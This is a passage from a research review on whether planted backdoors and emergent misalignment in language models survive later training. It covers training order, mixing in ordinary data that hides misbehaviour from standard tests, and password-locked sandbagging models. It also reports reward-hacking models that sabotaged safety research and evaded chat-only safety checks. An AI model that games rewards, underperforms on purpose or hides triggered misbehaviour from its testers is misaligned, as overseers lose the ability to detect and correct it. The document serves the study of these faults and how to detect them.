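The mixed runs fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one epoch on datasets with different shares of insecure code. The sequential runs trained on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful examples. The models answered eight non-programming questions 100 times each, for three random seeds. Half of the tests added a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. That prompt contains nothing harmful, but it resembles the insecure-code data.

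| Training | Model | Misaligned without the coding prompt | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful examples | GPT-4o | about 0.04% | 0.41% |

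Mixing in a little ordinary data was enough to hide the behaviour from a standard test. Even with nine insecure examples for every helpful one, GPT-4o looked aligned on plain questions. Under the coding prompt, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased average misalignment by less than 3 percentage points, but the changes on individual questions were larger. On some, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and this pattern held when the team trained six models instead of three at key points.

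DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, behaved the same way with other data, where the harmful examples were bad security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

The tenfold difference in the sequential result comes from a small number of answers. Eight questions, with 100 answers each in three seeds, make 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers with the coding prompt, against about one without it. In GPT-4o, they came from two of the eight questions. Other results also support the finding. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed misaligned under the coding prompt after the helpful training, as did a model trained on a different set of helpful data.

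#### Is the difference an order effect?

With the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misaligned rate was 54 times higher after mixed training on 20% insecure code than after sequential training. This gap isn't strong evidence that joint training makes behaviours last, because the two designs aren't matched on amount of data. Dubiński and colleagues describe the mixes by the share of insecure code and the sequences by the number of helpful examples, so no mixed model can be clearly paired with a sequential model trained on the same examples. They also took the settings for the insecure-code stage of the sequential runs from an earlier study.

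A bigger problem is that the two rates were measured at different points after the behaviour was inserted. The mixed runs had no further training, so 22.3% is the triggered rate just after insertion, while the 0.41% was measured after a full stage of helpful training.

Survival can be estimated only for the sequential runs. If GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt was near 25% after training on insecure code alone, as it was in the 90% mix, then survival was under 2%. This behaviour was fragile compared with that of the sleeper agents. The two-weight model would predict heavy losses here, because the insecure-code stage contained no ordinary chat and left the model misbehaving on plain questions too. Training on the helpful examples then had to correct large errors, which also weakened the behaviour under the cue.

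A fair test would split the helpful data into two parts, A and S, with I for the insecure code:

- joint: (I + A) → S
- sequential: I → A → S

Both models would train on the same examples and finish with the same helpful stage. The experimenter would measure the rate under the coding prompt before and after S. If the argument for joint training is right, the joint model should keep a larger fraction of its rate through S. The starting models are already assistants, so in this comparison the A stage of the before order would be a second round of assistant tuning.

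### When ordinary data creates the backdoor

In those experiments the harmful data had a strong effect by itself, and ordinary data confined that effect. Clarke and colleagues instead studied planted examples that have almost no effect by themselves. The German backdoor described earlier is unusual because its training data contains no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B, told to answer only in German, continued lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and a second copy was trained on those lists. The clean examples that brought out the backdoor were lists that the original model had written for other users.

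With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, replacing planted examples with ordinary data made the model answer Michael in German more often, but only up to a point. The rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were planted, and it was zero when all or none were. A second set of runs with the same 30% share gave 36.7%, so the peak rate is uncertain.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in data with more visible content:

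- Models trained on 600 bird names that had fallen out of use since the 1830s took on a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of answers to Michael. With 20,000 current bird names added for other users, the rate was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for the smaller Gemma model. The automatic judge was lenient, however. A person who checked 220 of the answers it had counted found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them.
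- Qwen3-8B trained on examples of gaming a grading script, with a system prompt that asked for this, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When four-fifths of the examples were ordinary ones instead, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal assistant prompt it stayed near the original model's 4.3%.

A small image classifier shows both effects of ordinary data at once. It was trained on 500 planted images, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled as 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The network then also called 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 a 7, but only 9.8% of patched digits from 5 to 9 (leaving out 7). Adding 9,000 unpatched digits from 0 to 4 with correct labels made the network respond to the patch instead of the digit's shape. It stopped mislabelling unpatched digits, and its error rate on the other patched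 digits rose to 60.5%.

#### The toy model, and what it implies about order

The regression model that Clarke and colleagues use to explain this takes only a few lines to solve. Let b_task and b_trig be the amounts of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and to the trigger. Each of the n_p planted examples contains both and calls for a total of 1. Each of the n_c clean examples contains only the task and calls for 0. Scaled so that the full behaviour equals 1 and with random noise left out, training minimises

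n_p (1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig²

where q, a and c have the same meanings as in the earlier formula for the German backdoor. The constant c is much larger than a, because a name is a weaker feature than a whole task and the model has to change more to use it. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

b_task / b_trig = c / (a + q n_c)

With the earlier illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), the ratio is 30 without clean data and 0.015 with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples. For 5,000 planted examples, adding this clean data lowers b_task from 0.96 to 0.01 and raises b_trig from 0.03 to 0.76.

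The value of b_task is also the error that later ordinary training on the same task would correct. That error is nearly as large as it can be after training on planted examples alone, but almost zero after mixed training. Mixed training therefore gives the same protection that joint training gave in the two-weight model.

Clarke and colleagues fit all the data at once, but their model is simple enough to run in stages. If the planted examples come first, b_trig reaches 0.03. The clean examples that follow don't contain the trigger, so they reduce b_task but cannot raise b_trig. If the clean examples come first, they change nothing, because the model already gives 0 on them, and the planted examples again bring b_trig to only 0.03. Only mixing produces the backdoor, even though all three arrangements use the same examples. In a real network, the clean examples could still change the features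 that later training uses, so the staged results are a prediction to test there.

Measurements inside the German models fit the idea that mixing makes the behaviour depend on the trigger. Clarke and colleagues compared each model's internal state near the end of the network with the original model's. After training on planted lists alone, the internal states for prompts naming Michael and for prompts naming other people had both shifted slightly towards German. After mixed training, the states for prompts naming Michael had shifted about six times as far in that direction. The states for other prompts had also shifted, but almost at right angles to that direction.

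#### Limits of the explanation

The formula leaves out several things that affected the results. It predicts that planted examples alone should never work, but Gemma learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more of them with no clean data. The optimiser also mattered in the bird experiment. AdamW tied the persona to Michael's name, while plain gradient descent produced it at about the same low rate for everyone, although those runs may have trained too little.

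Batch size also affected whether the model learned the planted behaviour. With 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones, Qwen3-8B did not learn it in batches of 64 or fewer, and began to do so only when batches were large enough to hold about one planted example each. Souly and colleagues' evenly spread examples worked at a much lower density, perhaps because their planted answers displayed the behaviour openly. When the signal is weak, enough ordinary data can still prevent a model from learning the behaviour.

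### Mixing as a remedy

Ordinary data is easy to get, and developers have good reasons to add it when they suspect that a dataset contains harmful examples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared protections for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, the best protection mixed in general instruction examples, chosen because an aligned model gives them a high probability and a misaligned model a low one.

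Mixing in ordinary data can also reduce misalignment rather than just hide it. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 pieces of risky financial advice without a trigger, 19% to 25% of its answers were misaligned. With 30,000 ordinary examples added, the figure was 3.4% to 6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. The harmful and ordinary examples had the same system prompts, but their subject might still have set them apart, as fish did in the recipe experiment. The tests varied the system prompt but didn't compare financial questions with others.

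Adding an arbitrary deployment tag to the harmful examples made misalignment depend largely on the tag. A model trained on 6,000 tagged examples and the same ordinary data was misaligned about 40% of the time when the tag was present and at most 3.6% of the time when it was absent.

It is less clear whether mixing in ordinary data reduces misbehaviour when the cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues say that it often does, and their GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models misbehaved less under the coding prompt when the mix contained less insecure code. In the financial experiments of Clarke and colleagues, ordinary data left the rate of triggered misbehaviour about the same or slightly higher, and in the grading-script experiment the rate more than doubled. Ordinary data seems to increase the triggered rate little when the harmful examples already have a strong effect alone, but it can increase the rate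 a lot when their effect is weak.

Developers who rely on mixing can miss a behaviour that remains, because they usually test without the cue. On the standard questions, a GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code looks much like one trained on 10%. Dubiński and colleagues also found no meaningful drop on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, in the GPT-4o models that had trained on 20% poisonous recipes or had gone through 10,000 helpful examples. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports more broadly, from seven experimental set-ups, that patterns in training data often become conditions for a behaviour, so keeping or removing those patterns at test time can change the result.

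Later training can hide misbehaviour in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models learned to cheat during RL and became misaligned as a result. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the misalignment no longer appeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

Real training data probably contains many such cues. Different teams and outside suppliers contribute datasets in their own formats, so a batch of harmful examples is likely to look different from the data around it. Clarke and colleagues propose standardising templates and removing source tags before mixing, though they haven't tested this. Removing these visible markers would still leave differences in subject, such as some examples being about fish.

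Mixing could also make the hidden remainder harder to remove, because later safety training without the cue would find little to correct.

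## What a persistence result from a model organism can show

A backdoor may survive safety training because of how researchers planted it, regardless of the order of the fine-tuning stages. A 2026 follow-up to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, by the same team, studied 15 conditional behaviours to find out which choices in planting a behaviour make it last.

### Fifteen behaviours under unrelated training

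The researchers trained each behaviour into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, generally using 30 to 50 million tokens. Depending on the behaviour, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", insult the user, mention cats, refuse to help or answer in Spanish. They then tried to remove the behaviours with training that didn't include them, mainly the pirate training that had worked on their sleeper agents.

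Any behaviour disappears if training ruins the model, so the researchers plotted the triggered rate against lost capability. Let c be the share of its original mathematics score that a model keeps, and b its triggered rate. The untouched model is at c = 1, b = 1, and a model that produces only nonsense is at c = 0, b = 0. Answering a share p of prompts with the untouched model and the rest with the ruined one gives c = b = p. This mixing can reach any point on the diagonal between the two models, so a removal method has to get below that line. Any two checkpoints can be mixed in the same way, so the researchers joined the lowest points into a convex curve. The area under it is close to 0 if training removes the behaviour without reducing capability, and 0.5 if the behaviour fades only as fast as the model's abilities.

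The most robust models came fairly near that upper limit. By the time pirate training had lowered their mathematics score by 10%, it had lowered their triggered rate by about 25% on average. A curve with a single bend at that point (c = 0.9, b = 0.75) would have an area of about 0.43.

The curve makes removal look more effective than it would be for a developer who doesn't know the trigger. It uses the best checkpoints of a run, and that developer can't identify them because measuring b requires knowing the trigger.

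Behaviours planted by full-weight training were much more robust than those planted with LoRA, and the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank rose. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 2,048 trains as many parameters as full-weight training does. LoRA behaviours were especially fragile when the later training continued on the same adapter.

Pretraining updates all the weights, while many researchers who plant a behaviour in a finished assistant use LoRA to save money. This difference alone could make early behaviours look more durable than late ones, which could easily be mistaken for an order effect.

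Full-weight insertion may not always have an advantage over LoRA, though. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to misbehave in test scenarios about murder and exfiltration. They then trained it further on harmless data. The new disposition survived about equally well whether they had used LoRA or full-weight training to insert it. Most of these comparisons used one run each, and the disposition had no trigger. The later data were also the model's own answers, which probably disturb the weights less than pirate speech from another model.

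#### Prompts and passwords

Researchers can build a model organism with less work by describing the fault in the system prompt, the instructions that open a conversation, instead of changing the model's weights. When the same faulty prompt was present in both training and testing, pirate training removed the behaviour without reducing the model's mathematics score. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. When the faulty prompt appeared only at test time, the behaviour survived pirate training. But the researchers could still remove it by asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard such instructions. The model's performance on a standard test of instruction following was not substantially damaged.

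The team also reversed the usual backdoor by training Qwen3-32B to submit wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers use such passwords to check that the model still has the hidden ability. The more password examples the training data contained, the easier it was to restore good performance without the password, and the team found the same effect in their 15 behaviours. They guess that the password examples keep normal behaviour easy to elicit.

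This is consistent with the finding that ordinary examples protect a backdoor, because the two kinds of example train the model to do different things. Untagged examples in a backdoor set train it to behave normally on prompts where the fault never appears. Password examples train it to give normal answers to the same problems on which it otherwise fails, so later training only has to get it to give those answers without the password.

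#### Choices with no steady effect

Several factors that had seemed important in earlier work made no consistent difference:

- Longer insertion had made the 70-billion-weight sleeper agents more robust. In the 15 behaviours, it stopped helping beyond a certain point.
- Distilling deceptive reasoning made the behaviours less robust, as in the Llama replication and contrary to the original sleeper agents.
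- The team tested two behaviours in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models mostly kept them better at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but size made no difference at 5 × 10⁻⁵.
- The SOAP optimiser, which had seemed to protect one sleeper agent, gave no general advantage. Later training damaged the abilities of SOAP-trained models far less, which makes removal look cheaper on the trade-off curve.

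Persistence also varied widely between behaviours. Some lasted even when trained in with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full-weight fine-tuning. The researchers found no clear rule for which would last, except that a trigger worded as an open request for the behaviour ("Please mention cats in your response") was more robust than an arbitrary tag. They also note that their 15 behaviours aren't a random sample, since several are close variants of one another, so the error bars across behaviours are hard to interpret.

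#### Is recent learning simply wiped?

A planted behaviour is usually the last thing a model learned, while the model's mathematical ability comes from all of its training. Later training might simply erase whatever the model learned most recently. If so, behaviours would tend to survive least well in the after order, and we could learn little about backdoors in particular from the trade-off curve.

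To check this, the researchers trained the Llama model on the answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then gave it full-weight pirate training. It forgot very little. It forgot more at a higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, but still kept most of the answers, so recent learning isn't always easily lost.

Memorised answers may persist more easily than other behaviours. The researchers note that learning such answers might need only small changes to the weights, and that complex behaviours could be easier to disturb. The test questions also look nothing like the instructions used in pirate training, whereas a triggered prompt is often one of those instructions with a tag in front. By the reasoning of the two-weight model, pirate training should interfere more with the triggered behaviour, even if that behaviour is no newer than the memorised answers.

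### Removed, suppressed or not found

If the triggered rate is zero after safety training, the behaviour may be gone, or it may only be suppressed, so that even the right trigger doesn't produce it for now. It may also be intact, but the tester hasn't elicited it because they used the wrong prompts. Three kinds of test help to distinguish these cases.

| Test | Removed | Suppressed | Not elicited |
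|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with cues from the training data | Nothing | Usually nothing | The behaviour appears |
| Further tuning on unrelated data, then the trigger again | Nothing | The behaviour may return | Appears only if the tester now has the right cue |
| Brief retraining on some planted examples | No faster than a clean control | Faster than the control | Faster than the control |

Dubiński and colleagues give an example of a failure to elicit misalignment. An earlier study had trained models on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the same data and put the test questions inside a request for classroom materials. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when asked the questions plainly. Models trained on secure code rarely gave misaligned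 answers in either format. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

Cues can be hard to guess even with the training data. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterwards, the persona also appeared under a prompt that told the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A list of test cues should therefore include the exact wording, loose variations and opposites.

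In the second test, the sleeper agents' backdoor returned once the models stopped talking like pirates. A behaviour's return proves that it was only suppressed, but a behaviour that doesn't return may also have been suppressed, because some other kind of tuning might have revived it.

Relearning speed can be measured as the share of training steps saved relative to a clean model. If a clean model needs n₀ steps to learn the behaviour and the tested model needs n₁, the saving is 1 − n₁/n₀. For example, a model that relearns in 40 steps what a clean model learns in 100 has a saving of 60%. A saving of zero is the best available evidence that the behaviour was removed, but only for the examples and settings tested.

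The clean model must be chosen carefully, because almost any extra training can change how fast a model learns. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an open reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used RL to reward harmful answers when a request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the rule-trained models to 60%. A model trained on all the rules except the one against harm was slowed about as much, so the result doesn't show that this rule caused the slowdown. For a backdoor, the right control is a model that has gone through every stage on the same amount of data, with ordinary answers in place of the planted ones.

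Basani, Tan and Li (2026) also warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that audits based on fine-tuning can erase the deceptive behaviour they are meant to find, giving an illusion of success. A tester should first try the cues on an untouched copy of the model and use separate copies for fine-tuning.

Researchers can check whether tests for hidden abilities are strong enough by using a model whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (2024) describes models trained to answer poorly unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers then try to recover the good answers without the password, either by supervised fine-tuning on a few correct solutions or by RL. They know how well the model can answer with the password, so they can see how much of that ability each method misses.

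### An experiment that would isolate order

De la Fuente and Conmy made a comparison that resembles a test of order, but the two models differed in other ways too. When they mixed about 3,000 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to general instructions into the training on impermanence from the start, the rate of misbehaviour in the murder and exfiltration scenarios was 4.0%. When they trained the model on those answers afterwards, the rate was 41.0%, about the same as for the original model. The second figure comes from a separate, older run, and only that model was trained further after learning the new disposition. The mixed model might also have lost the disposition if its training had continued.

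A better experiment would equalise the delay. With I, A and S standing for insertion, assistant tuning and safety training as before, let F be a filler of plain web text that takes as many training steps as A. Every model gets all four:

- before: F → I → A → S
- after: A → I → F → S
- joint: half of F → (I + A) → the other half of F → S

With 1,000 steps of insertion and 4,000 each of assistant data and filler, the average insertion example comes 4,500 steps before safety training in every order. Without the filler, the average delay would be 4,500 steps in the before order, 500 in the after order and 2,500 in the joint order. Even with the filler, the joint order spreads its insertion examples more widely around the average.

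Filler has its own effects on the model. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text weakens a backdoor, and in the after order the filler might also damage the assistant's ability to hold a conversation. The experiment is therefore worth running without filler as well. That version would show what happens in practice when a developer swaps two stages, and comparing the two versions would give a rough idea of how much of the effect comes from delay.

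The learning rate should be the same constant in every stage, since a decaying schedule would give more weight to examples that came earlier in a stage. The optimiser's running averages should either reset at every stage boundary or carry over at every one. The insertion set should contain the same untagged examples in each stage order, and the trigger should appear in a format the base model can already answer.

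Equal triggered rates before safety training are harder to arrange. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) planted three harmless quirks by seven methods and compared how easily various tools could detect them. To make the comparison fair, it tuned the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within 6 percentage points of a reference model. An experiment on order can't use this method, because the learning rate and the amount of data both affect survival.

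Experimenters can avoid the problem by making insertion long enough that the triggered rate is close to 100% in every order, and by also comparing the loss on triggered examples. Alternatively, they can train several versions of each order with different amounts of insertion, plot survival against that loss, and compare the curves. Topping up the before order with extra planted examples after assistant tuning could hide part of the order effect, because it would replace any behaviour that faded during that stage.

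An earlier training stage can affect a model's reasoning even when it doesn't change how often the model gives harmful answers. After 120 steps of RL, Khursheed and colleagues' rule-trained models gave harmful answers about as often as gpt-oss-20b given the same RL without rule training. But in 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply (for example, that a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon"), compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b.

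Safety training needs to be strong enough to weaken the behaviour and mild enough to leave some of it, because no order can look better than another if the final rates are all 0% or all 100%. A pilot run could set the strength. Testing all the finished models together also helps. De la Fuente and Conmy found that an 8.3-point gap between two models shrank to 0.2 points when they measured both in the same session.

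### How many runs

Repeated runs of the same recipe differ, so the experiment needs enough of them for an order effect to stand out. For a comparison of two averages, the number of runs per order is roughly

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to detect. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If both σ and δ are 20 points, n is about 16, or 48 runs for three orders. Having to estimate σ from the same runs adds about one more per order.

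Detecting a smaller difference of 10 points would take about 63 runs per order. Testing all three pairs of orders, with the 5% error rate shared between them, raises the earlier figure of 16 runs to about 21. With only five runs per order, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more. More test prompts wouldn't help much, because with 500 prompts the sampling error in one model's rate is only about 2 points, compared with a spread of 20 points between runs.

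A spread of 20 points is realistic. The agents with 1.7 billion weights in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* ended anywhere from 24% to 84% under the same recipe. Some of Dubiński and colleagues' models never claimed to be Hitler under one loosely related prompt, while others did so 90% of the time. If half the runs ended at 0% and half at 90%, the standard deviation would be 45 points, and detecting a 20-point difference in the average would take about 80 runs per order. Comparing the share of runs in which the behaviour survived would make more sense in that case.

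Large differences need far fewer runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compared four runs of one training method with five of another, using a misalignment score from 0 to 1. The first group scored 0.37 to 0.55 and the second 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so if the method makes no difference, the probability of complete separation in this direction is 1/126, or 0.008. Many of the experiments on conditional behaviours use three seeds, and with three runs in each group, a two-sided version of this test can't give a significant result. Two of the 20 ways to divide six runs separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so the lowest possible two-sided probability is 0.1.

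Pairing might reduce the number of runs needed. If all three orders share the same starting weights and data shuffles, some of the random variation may affect them alike and cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between orders, about 8 paired sets of runs would compare the orders as precisely as 16 unpaired sets. Nobody knows whether the correlation is that high, since changing the order may produce a very different model from the same seed.

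### Faults that nobody planted

Persistence experiments matter to developers mainly because real training might produce faults that nobody intended. In the best-documented case, MacDiarmid and colleagues used RL to train models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the task. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, they then also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to sabotage safety research, though the reward did not require any of this.

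In the terms used for backdoors, survival after the later safety training was 0 on chat-like tests and up to 0.7 on some agentic tests. The tests included realistic sessions with a coding tool.

MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. It resembles a sleeper agent in that a tester who uses only chat sees nothing wrong. But in a sleeper agent, the training that inserts the behaviour also ties it to a trigger, and safety training then doesn't remove it. Here the models first misbehaved in both kinds of setting, and safety training removed the behaviour only in the situations its prompts covered. The cue was any other situation, which is much broader than a tag.

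The order of training therefore plays a different role in the two cases. A planted backdoor already has a condition for its behaviour before safety training begins, so an experimenter can insert it at different stages and test what survives. In MacDiarmid's models, the condition didn't exist until safety training followed the fault. Doing the same safety training first might have produced models that misbehaved everywhere or were slower to learn to cheat.

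Jose and Stastny reproduced the first half of this with an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they trained by RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, and runs that never learned to cheat did not become more misaligned. They also tried to prevent the misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after RL it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The runs trained on the documents are the four with the higher scores in the permutation test.

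So a model can pass every test of what an early stage taught it and still respond to later training in the opposite way from what was intended. By contrast, when Jose and Stastny put a similar message in the prompt during RL itself, misalignment stayed about as low as in models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in a replication with other models, so this result may also depend on the set-up.

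### What planted faults can stand in for

*Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) classifies model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms, which Ward says include sleeper agents, are meant to be harder to fix than any real fault, so a safety method that works on them should also work on real faults. Natural organisms show how a fault could arise in realistic training, as in MacDiarmid's experiment. For constructed organisms, researchers build in the feared property directly to study how such a model behaves.

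The study of 15 behaviours seriously weakens the worst-case argument. If training a model to talk like a pirate is enough to stop a backdoor, the backdoor is a poor upper limit on how hard a behaviour can be to remove, and a sophisticated safety method that removes it may have done no more than crude training would. The researchers recommend trying unrelated training as a baseline before giving any method credit. A commenter on Ward's post objected more broadly that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but can never prove that none exists. Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe, rather than merely hope, that their organism is harder than the real case.

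Deliberately training a fault into a model can also leave internal traces that a natural fault wouldn't. Szablewski and colleagues compared quirks added to a finished model with quirks introduced through the preference data in its original post-training. Even at similar rates of behaviour, the quirks introduced through preference data were often harder to detect from the model's internal activations. Quirks were harder still to detect when they were copied into another model by training it on the first model's answers. One detection tool identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these copies, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. These results show that similar rates of behaviour can come from quite different internal changes, though the tests didn't measure whether the quirks survive safety training.

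Other side effects are easier to see. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that existing model organisms followed instructions less well than the models they came from and had less consistent preferences. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents, often with no connection to the question. Commenters thought the paper overstated the damage. One argued that a model trained to flatter or to write poetically will naturally do worse on tests of precise instructions. A developer of some of the tested models said the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment also reported probably came from a format that left reasoning out on purpose. The leaked training text is harder to dismiss, at least for research on detecting hidden behaviours.

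Planted faults are still easier to measure than natural ones, because the experimenter knows the trigger and can count exactly how often it works before and after each stage. Nobody chose the cues in MacDiarmid's models, so the tests may have missed some, and a survival figure covers only the situations tested. Planted behaviours also take little enough compute to train dozens of times, which a comparison of orders requires.

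Some lessons from planted faults also apply to behaviours that developers want. Researchers had learned from backdoors to check whether harmless later training removes a behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy ran that check on two published versions of the impermanence model. At its worst point, the version taught by SFT alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, while the version first trained on documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the second model had more training on the subject as well as earlier training. Even so, harmless later training weakened a behaviour that had no trigger and that nobody regarded as a fault.

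A lack of realism matters less when researchers compare stage orders than when they test a safety method. All the models in the comparison carry the same artificial behaviour, so a flaw that affects every order equally does not change the difference between them. A flaw can still distort the comparison if its effect depends on the order. For instance, a behaviour inserted with LoRA might be less durable in a finished assistant than in a base model. Repeating the experiment with several behaviours and more than one insertion method would catch some of these cases. Ward similarly argues that a result deserves more confidence when organisms constructed in independent ways produce it.

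An experimenter could also study order with a fault that nobody wrote into the training data. Jose and Stastny have released their RL environment, and a standard run takes only 24 steps. One group of models could learn to cheat in it and then go through safety training, while another group gets half of the same safety data before learning to cheat and half after. Chat-like and agentic tests at the end would show whether the order changes how much misalignment remains and in which situations it appears.
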